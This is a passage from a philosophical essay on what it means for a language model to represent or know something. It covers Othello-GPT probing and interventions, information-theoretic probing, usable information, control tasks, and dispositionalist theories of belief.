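Harding also argues that a single activation carries no information by itself. Mutual information measures how much knowing one varying quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and a single vector doesn't vary. A message is informative only relative to a decoding scheme. For example, in the two-bit networks, the hidden activation (1, 0) goes with b = 0 in network 1 and with b = 1 in network 2. She therefore treats the whole pattern of activations h(D) as the primary vehicle and defines the information in one activation relative to a probe, as −H(g(h(s))).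 By this measure, an activation can carry a lot of information relative to a probe that is confident but wrong.

This concession rules out the simplest form of realism, on which the vector alone has content. But the decoding scheme that matters is in the later layers, which are part of the network. Given the pattern (1, 0), the output step returns 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2, whether or not anyone runs a probe. A realist can therefore say that a state claim describes an activation together with the layers that use it.

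Two of Harding's other concessions are more serious problems for the realist. She makes representation a matter of degree, and thinks the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what we want to explain. This seems tolerable, since "tall" also needs a threshold and people still have heights. She also allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that researchers can't change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. That is harder for a realist to accept, because the content itself would then be indeterminate.

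### Othello-GPT

The standard case for realism is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move from the earlier moves, written as a list such as "F5 D6 C3". The network had eight layers, activations of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. They did not give it the rules or a board, or tell it which squares are neighbours.

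Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To test for memorization, they trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

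They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but no lower than 25.4% on the random network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and edited the activation x by gradient descent until the probe reported a different disc there:

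x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the altered board, L is the loss of the probe p, and α is the step size. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers still draw on unedited activations from earlier positions. In one case the next layer restored the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit at each following layer, five layers in all. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 test cases, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 in which no legal game can reach the altered board.

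### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this depended on the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels but only 75.0% with black and white as labels, where non-linear probes reached 98.7%.

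The reason is the same one that made b unreadable in network 2. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Colour is therefore an XOR-like combination of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from features that encode the two separately.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector at every layer instead of running gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

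Later work found the same structure in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess-playing models also work only when pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours". *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several variants of Othello and found that interventions with the probe for one variant worked nearly as well on another, which suggests that the variants share a vehicle.

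*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and retrained the linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to chance (33%), and the paper concludes that the board representation is unique. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but a non-linear copy could survive, as Harding notes about a similar erasure method. The probes also leave out some structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of separate probes treats square and colour as one concept, although they are distinct.

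Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, which sounds unfriendly to realism. For example, if a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A realist can reply that both descriptions imply the same activations and effects, so the difference between them isn't a difference in the network. By contrast, replacing "black" with "mine" led to a simpler intervention that worked, and it fits the discovery that some attention heads attend only to one's own moves and others only to the opponent's. The description using "black" was worse because of facts about the network, which counts somewhat in favour of realism.

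### Reading the board or reading the moves

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use Othello-GPT as part of a broader argument that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. Internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognizable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They argue that the activations of language models meet all five. For Othello-GPT, probes provide evidence that the activations carry information, and interventions provide evidence that they cause behaviour. Training counts as a selection process because it favours weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations in evolution, changes to the weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference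 doesn't matter, since both processes set a standard by which a state can work well or badly.

They also raise a serious worry that the activations may record only the history of moves. A powerful probe could extract the moves, learn the rules of Othello from its own training labels, and compute the board itself. It would then score well even if the network did not represent the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about the non-linear probes in the original study.

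Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the interventions changed the network's moves in the expected way, so the network must use what the probes found. A sceptic could answer that the interventions changed the recorded moves into ones that lead to the altered board, and that the network then computed legal moves from the new record. But the interventions worked at least as well on the impossible boards, which no legal list of moves leads to. The sceptic would have to suppose that the interventions wrote an illegal history into the activations and that the network processed it correctly.

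The later linear probes allow a more direct test, because a linear probe is too simple to work out all the flips in a game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well a linear probe does when given only where players placed discs, without the flips. For black and white, it got about 76% of squares right. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes did roughly as well from activations, so their black-and-white score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "theirs", placement alone gave about 80%, and adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, which is most of what knowing the flips could add. The worry was therefore justified for linear probes that predict absolute colour, but not for those that predict whose disc it is.

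Othello-GPT does fairly well by Harding's criteria. The probes are successful, and the interventions show that the network uses the information and can misrepresent the board, since after an edit it treats a disc as belonging to the wrong player and predicts moves accordingly. (A later section covers general doubts about such interventions.) The interventions don't show that misrepresentation explains the network's own mistakes. To test that, a researcher could take positions where the network predicts an illegal move, correct any squares that the probes read wrongly, and see whether the prediction improves.

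The board representation explains only part of how the network predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. With few empty squares left, it may find legal moves by a simpler method. Editing the board representation in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988. The researchers suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, and that the board representation belongs to only one of them.

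The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello-GPT case to support the claim that language models build world models and, with qualifications, that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't establish anything more. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately thin notion of understanding, which requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to its target and supports reliable predictions. In this sense, Othello-GPT plausibly understands which moves are legal. Goldstein and Levinstein require more for a mind, including stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

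## The view that state claims report what a probe can recover

Operationalists about internal states take "the model represents Z" to mean that a probe from a stated family, trained on stated data, can recover Z from the model's activations. On this view, the claim is partly about the probe. The computer scientist John Hewitt makes a similar point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about a 2019 paper he wrote with Percy Liang. He compares probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's results depend on its own abilities as well as on the representations it is given.

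Hewitt writes that researchers usually start from a broad hypothesis that the model has developed a notion of some property and encodes it because this helps with its task. Nobody can test that directly, so they test a narrower claim that a specific family of functions, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use features of the activations to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline does. Hewitt presents this claim as a replacement for the broad hypothesis. An operationalist goes further and says that the original hypothesis should never have meant anything more than the narrower claim.

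### Mutual information and a probe's loss

In its simplest form, the view puts no restriction on the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is best understood as estimating mutual information, the quantity I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) from Harding's information criterion. The entropy H(Z) is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible labels. Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe supplies its own estimate of these probabilities, q(z|h), and its average cross-entropy loss has two parts:

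loss = H(Z|h) + E[D_KL(p(·|h) ‖ q(·|h))]

The second part is the probe's error, which is never negative. So H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Z;h), and the gap is exactly that error. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(Z) at 3.61 bits, and their probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech.

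A better probe always gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex. Other researchers worry that a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction a false dichotomy because the two are no different in terms of information.

### The triviality objection

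Pimentel and colleagues also saw that this version of the view makes probing almost pointless. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on data can't add information about Z: for any function c, I(Z;c(x)) ≤ I(Z;x). A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't carry more information about Z than the prompt does. If different prompts always produce different activations, the activations can't carry less either, because some function recovers the prompt from them, and the inequality applies to that function too.

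The text of a logic problem determines whether its conclusion follows. Under these conditions, so do the activations at every layer, even if the network has done nothing to work out the answer. Hewitt compares the network to a camera. Anyone can train a classifier to label a camera's photographs, but we don't say that the camera has learned to classify images.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show a further difficulty. They trained deep probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, on a multilingual BERT and on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in Basque its loss was higher, at 0.36 bits against 0.29. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because a BERT activation also identifies the word and so carries at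 least as much information as the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. So even with powerful probes, they were partly measuring how easily a probe can learn to extract the property. They recommend studying this "ease of extraction" but don't define it.

### Distinct prompts, distinct activations

The argument works only if different prompts produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this, reasoning that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved it in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) for decoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Most current text generators have this design.

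Let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last token of prompt s in a network with weights θ. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and that training takes finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′.

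The proof considers the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every component of the network must be real-analytic, meaning roughly that a power series describes it near each point. Attention and common smooth activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic, and therefore so is D. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the final vector to the embedding of that token and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, the researchers set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch.

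Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Training for a finite number of steps doesn't change this. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it can't compress a region with volume into a set with none, so the weights still have a continuous distribution afterward.

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power 65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so on real hardware some long prompts must share a last-token vector. This doesn't apply to the activations at all positions taken together, since their number grows with the prompt. Collisions still seem to be extremely rare among ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared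 about 5 billion pairs, drawn from 100,000 prompts, on several models and found no vectors less than 10⁻⁶ apart, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. This takes at most T × |V| trials for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V|, instead of one trial for each of the |V|^T possible prompts. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. According to the theorem, the last vector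 alone also determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

How much can be recovered from activations still depends on the method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed prompts from GPT-2's last-layer activations, using a search that picks a token only at the end of each optimization. The search recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran longer with more candidate tokens, although the activations carried the same information in both cases.

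### Information in the output

The triviality extends to the model's behaviour. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, wanted to show that text written by a model under a hidden instruction can in principle identify that instruction. For this, they needed a version of the theorem for outputs, and an appendix sketches a proof. The model turns its final vector r into a probability for every possible next token:

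f(s; θ) = softmax(U · LN(r(s; θ)))

U is the last matrix and LN is a rescaling step. Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But all the components are still real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one choice of weights for which the two prompts give different outputs. Hu and colleagues describe such a choice. Their result relies on the same assumptions as the original theorem, including the one about real numbers.

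The complete list of next-token probabilities therefore carries as much information about the prompt as the activations do. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the model always answered YES, so its answers carried no information about validity. But the exact probabilities over the whole vocabulary would in principle identify the prompt, and so determine whether the conclusion follows. A researcher who says that the verdict is present inside the model but missing from its output can't be referring to mutual information, unless "output" means only the chosen word.

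### Usable information

The standard reply is to bring back the restriction on the probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

H_V(Z|h) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[h](Z)]

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z|∅) − H_V(Z|h)

Here f[h](Z) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing h, and "inf" is the lowest average loss that members of the family can achieve or approach. ∅ means that the predictor sees no activation. Xu and colleagues require the family to include the option of ignoring h, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is mutual information.

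Their main example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the decrypted text does, since unlimited computation would break the code. But a reader can predict the topic only from the decrypted text, so decryption raises the usable information from about zero. Usable information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with this measure, explains that this isn't a paradox, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

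The second two-bit network from the first section has hidden units that hold a and a XOR b, and it outputs b. The table gives the information, in bits, that each stage carries about b and about a XOR b when all four inputs are equally likely. V is the family of linear probes trained by logistic regression.

| Stage of network 2 | b: mutual | b: linear usable | a XOR b: mutual | a XOR b: linear usable |
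|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden units | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual information about b never changes, but the hidden layer makes b unreadable for a linear probe and the output step makes it readable again. Meanwhile, a XOR b becomes readable in the hidden layer and then disappears. These changes describe what the network does at each step, which mutual information mostly misses. (The zero for b in the hidden units restates the earlier result that logistic regression can do no better there than a probability of one half.)

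Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. If every sentence were numbered with a unique integer, the integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but nobody would use it to study language. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. On their account, choosing a family V amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property.

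Hewitt and colleagues also refine the comparison with a baseline. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the word. They therefore train one probe on the word's context-free vector alone and another on that vector together with the activation, and take the difference between the two scores. They tried this on ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks. Subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe trained on the activation alone gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. With the new method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss of part-of-speech information between the layers was a loss of access to the word's identity.

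Pimentel and colleagues' "ease of extraction" could also depend on how much data the probe gets. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a form of mutual information for an observer who learns from limited data. This quantity too can increase with processing.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure for high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is smaller for simpler families.

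### Control tasks and description length

A stated family of probes may still be powerful enough to memorize the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it as the label wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

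| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task. It is far better at memorizing, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

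Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from easier access to word identity. In his blog post, Hewitt also compares ELMo with a baseline that has random contextual weights. A non-linear probe scored 97.1% on that baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest no benefit from training, but selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer.

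Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks just penalize memorization. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, and learning what individual words mean is surely part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes the language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier, found another problem with control tasks. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe. If it did, the probe should learn those labels equally well from any representation.

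In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender has to transmit a description of the probe and whatever the probe leaves uncertain about the labels. A probe that memorizes a random tag for thousands of words needs a long description, so it scores poorly despite its high accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues note that this makes the exact form of the probe less important, but that the researcher still has to decide how to encode probes and therefore which ones count as simple.

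### World models

Researchers can also build such restrictions into the definition of a representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. In their scheme, the world w produces data α(w), such as a review that a customer writes, and the network's early layers f₁ turn the data into an activation. The activation contains a world model if there are functions φ and g such that

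φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The function φ maps the world to a simplified description of it, such as the reviewer's mood, and g is a probe that reads the same description from the activation. Both must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise any g would qualify, since one could define φ as whatever g returns. In practice φ may be only a human labeller's judgement, so "simple" can't always have a mathematical definition.

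Two further conditions address the triviality objection. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can read it from the output. Given the theorems about prompts and outputs, nothing could meet either condition if the functions were unrestricted. If the functions must be linear, some features meet the conditions and others don't. In network 2, the bit a XOR b meets both, because a linear probe can read it from the hidden units but not from the input or the output, as the table shows. The bit b fails the "learned" condition in both networks because the input already contains it.

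Even an impressive result may not meet the "learned" condition. Researchers have found linear representations of geography in language models, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. The finding alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned one.

For a world model to count as causal, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also require that the description determine some varying aspect of the output. They add this condition because a linear map from a high-dimensional activation can easily pick out something that the later layers ignore. A strict operationalist, who takes a state claim to report only what a probe can recover, wouldn't need it.

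### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brain scans. They train classifiers on patterns of activity to predict, say, which of two pictures a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein reject as false an inference behind many such studies, which they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that a classifier will exploit any difference between the patterns, and researchers often don't know which difference it has found. Also, the rest of the brain may not be able to extract the information that an experimenter can. They recommend connecting what the classifier finds to people's behaviour.

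A common defence is that a linear classifier only does what a neuron could do by weighting its inputs. This defence is much stronger for transformers than for brains. Each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so the classifier works with a summary that no neuron receives. A probe on the residual stream reads the same vector that the next layer receives, and apart from some rescaling, that layer starts by multiplying the vector by matrices. If a property is linearly decodable, the next layer could pick it out in one step, but it may not, as with the unused bit in network 1.

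An operationalist can reply that the dictum is about evidence, while the operational view is about what "represents" means. If it just means "decodable by this family of probes", then decodability can't be poor evidence for representation. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the main reason for asking what a model represents, which is to explain what the model does.

### A claim about a pair

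An advantage of this view is that it makes state claims specific enough to test. It replaces the vague claim that Othello-GPT "represents the board" with the claim that a linear probe can recover the colour of each disc. That claim turned out to be largely false, but linear probes did work once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour. Two laboratories that disagree about such a claim can settle it by training the same probe on the same data.

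The drawback is that the claim now concerns both the model and the probe family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", which makes it look epistemic in the physicists' terms. Switching from linear to non-linear probes can change "doesn't represent b" to "represents b" with no change in the network. Comparing models also becomes awkward, because a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has more parameters than one on a vector of 768, so using linear probes for both models doesn't test them equally.

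*Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that estimates of usable information assume that training and held-out examples come from the same distribution. Villuri and colleagues' classifier also worked on logical structures absent from its training data, which is a stronger result than the definition requires.

A claim can be relative to a family of probes without being subjective. Once a researcher has fixed the family and the distribution of prompts, the activations determine how much usable information they carry, just as they determine which side of a given probe's boundary they fall on. But nothing so far determines which family to use. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which one is correct, and among the researchers they cite, some favour simple probes, some complex probes, and some a range of both. One group defines the family through the network's own weights.

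That last option moves the operationalist close to Harding's position that the later layers determine which probes are plausible. It seems the right choice for anyone who wants to explain the model's answers, but it turns the claim back into one about the network. For other purposes the researcher can choose freely. An engineer who wants to flag invalid conclusions with a linear probe, because it takes little compute, needs to know only whether the probe can detect them on the prompts the system will receive, not whether the model ever uses the information the probe recovers.

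## The view that state claims report patterns of behaviour

To call someone an extravert is to say how she tends to act and react. Something in her brain produces these tendencies, but being an extravert consists in having them, whatever their cause. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief works in the same way. On this kind of view, "the model knows that the conclusion follows" is a claim about what the model does and would do in other circumstances. It could be true whatever the activations looked like, as long as they supported that behaviour.

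### Dispositions to act

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle analysed many mental states as dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Belief is difficult to analyse this way because it doesn't lead to any particular action by itself. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

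Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, in a formulation that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*. On his account, someone believes P if she tends to do things that would get her what she wants in a world where P and her other beliefs are true. She desires P if she tends to do things that would make P true in a world where her beliefs are true.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory of this kind narrow if it mentions only behaviour and transitions to other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion, and wide if it also mentions conscious experience. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide. In his example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and so on. A believer might still keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings, or wear a pair to put off a suitor. Nobody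 could list all these dispositions in advance, although people recognize new ones easily.

Schwitzgebel's main argument starts from why we care what others believe. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a completely different internal architecture. We could reserve "believes" for Trina and invent another word for Jordan. But we would then want a third word for what they have in common, and we would actually use that one, because what they have in common is what matters to us when, for example, we choose a birthday present for either of them.

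### Interpretation and real patterns

According to interpretationism, a view shared by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets an interpreter make sense of its behaviour as rational. Dennett calls predicting behaviour from such attributions taking the intentional stance. By this definition, thermometers might also count as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that interpretationists such as Dennett avoid this by requiring the attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

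*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) illustrates the requirement with someone who buys a cup of coffee. We could explain the purchase by her desire for coffee and her belief that buying it is the best way to get it, or by describing her cells. The cellular explanation is much more complex, and it doesn't improve our predictions about other circumstances enough to justify the complexity.

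Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" explains how a belief can be a fact about a system without being one of its components. Roughly, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits might alternate between 0 and 1 except for ten errors. Listing the digits takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the position of each error takes little more than 100, because each position takes about ten bits to specify. The alternation is a fact about the string whether or not anyone notices it, but it isn't one of the digits.

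In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, "it always answers YES" describes the model's 1,200 answers completely, so attributing knowledge of validity adds nothing. The answers it gave after four worked examples, 81.9% of which were right, do show a real pattern, though a noisy one. If they were split about equally between YES and NO, an interpreter who can work out which conclusions follow could record 1,200 of them in about 820 bits instead of 1,200.

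Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a chess example of a pattern of behaviour with no matching component. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can exploit this habit. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, since each one may come from a separate search. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way, and use the example only to show that such patterns are possible.

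On the interpretationist view, what someone believes can be partly indeterminate. Dennett accepts that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict her equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right. Smith and colleagues give the mild example of someone who says he left his keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. On the realist side, Harding similarly admits that it may be indeterminate which of two closely correlated properties a network represents.

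### Probes as indicators

On the behavioural view, a probe is an indicator of how a model will behave. A brain pattern that correlated with extraversion would help neuroscientists predict who enjoys parties, but being an extravert still wouldn't consist in having that pattern. Likewise, decoding validity from a model's activations matters to the extent that it helps predict what the model will do.

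On this view, a model can lack a state even when a probe for it succeeds. Schwitzgebel imagines a being whose architecture is as similar to ours as possible but who has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, criticize them or think less of people who wear them. He concludes that this being doesn't find them hideous, whatever is going on inside it. A model can also have a state that no probe detects, because the state could be like the chess program's habit, with no common internal cause for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues, who adopt an interpretationist view to ask what a deception detector should detect, give internal evidence slightly more weight. They allow that an explicit representation would "perhaps" be sufficient for a belief, but not that it is necessary.

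A dispositionalist could therefore extend the logic experiment by testing whether the classifier's score on a problem given without worked examples predicts how the model answers the same problem with them. If it does, the score indicates an ability that the model doesn't show without the examples. If it doesn't, the AUC of 0.96 describes the activations but has little to do with what the model knows.

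Realists will say that this view leaves out explanation, because knowledge is supposed to explain correct answers, not just summarize them. Schwitzgebel replies that dispositions can explain too, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. That is fair, but we can still ask what makes glass fragile, and realists ask the same kind of question when they ask how a network reaches its answers. A dispositionalist can agree that this is a good question but deny that its answer is part of the meaning of "knows".

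In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists also have something to explain. They hold that believing something requires a representation with the right content and causal role, so they have to say which representations play that role in governing a particular action. This is difficult for Othello-GPT, which seems to have several circuits for finding legal moves. Someone who claims only that the network is disposed to make legal moves doesn't have to decide which circuit is responsible. That limits the claim's usefulness to a researcher who wants to correct the network's errors, because they do have to decide.

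### Chatbots and language agents

Because Schwitzgebel thinks full belief involves consciousness, he introduces "belief*" for what a system has if it meets only the behavioural part of the definition. To believe* P, a language model must consistently output P when asked, often bring P up where it is relevant, and rarely deny P or claim not to know. It must also commonly draw the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs*, and keep doing all this until it gets contrary evidence.

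In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that models of the time probably had no belief* about this but did have a belief* that Paris is the capital of France. A single correct answer would not have been enough to tell these cases apart, and neither is a probe's correct reading on a single prompt.

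Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with memory and planning. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each agent's observations as sentences in a file. The language model then selects the important ones, generalizes from them, and plans the agent's day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, it would be hard to say what unified these conversations.

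They conclude that all viable narrow dispositionalist and interpretationist theories predict that language agents have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's wide theory, agents without consciousness would be borderline cases. But the language agent is an easy case, because its best candidate for a belief is a sentence in its memory file, where anyone can read it. Realists will probably accept it as a belief too. Realists and dispositionalists would disagree only about a sentence in the file that the program never retrieves. A dispositionalist would say that the agent doesn't believe it, since it makes no difference to what the agent does.

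Chatbots without such a file are harder cases. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a system that only produces text doesn't really act. They reply that a human confined to text could still have beliefs and desires, and they cite experiments with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously received offers. This is some evidence of beliefs and desires, but Stalnaker's definition requires much more than a few such adjustments.

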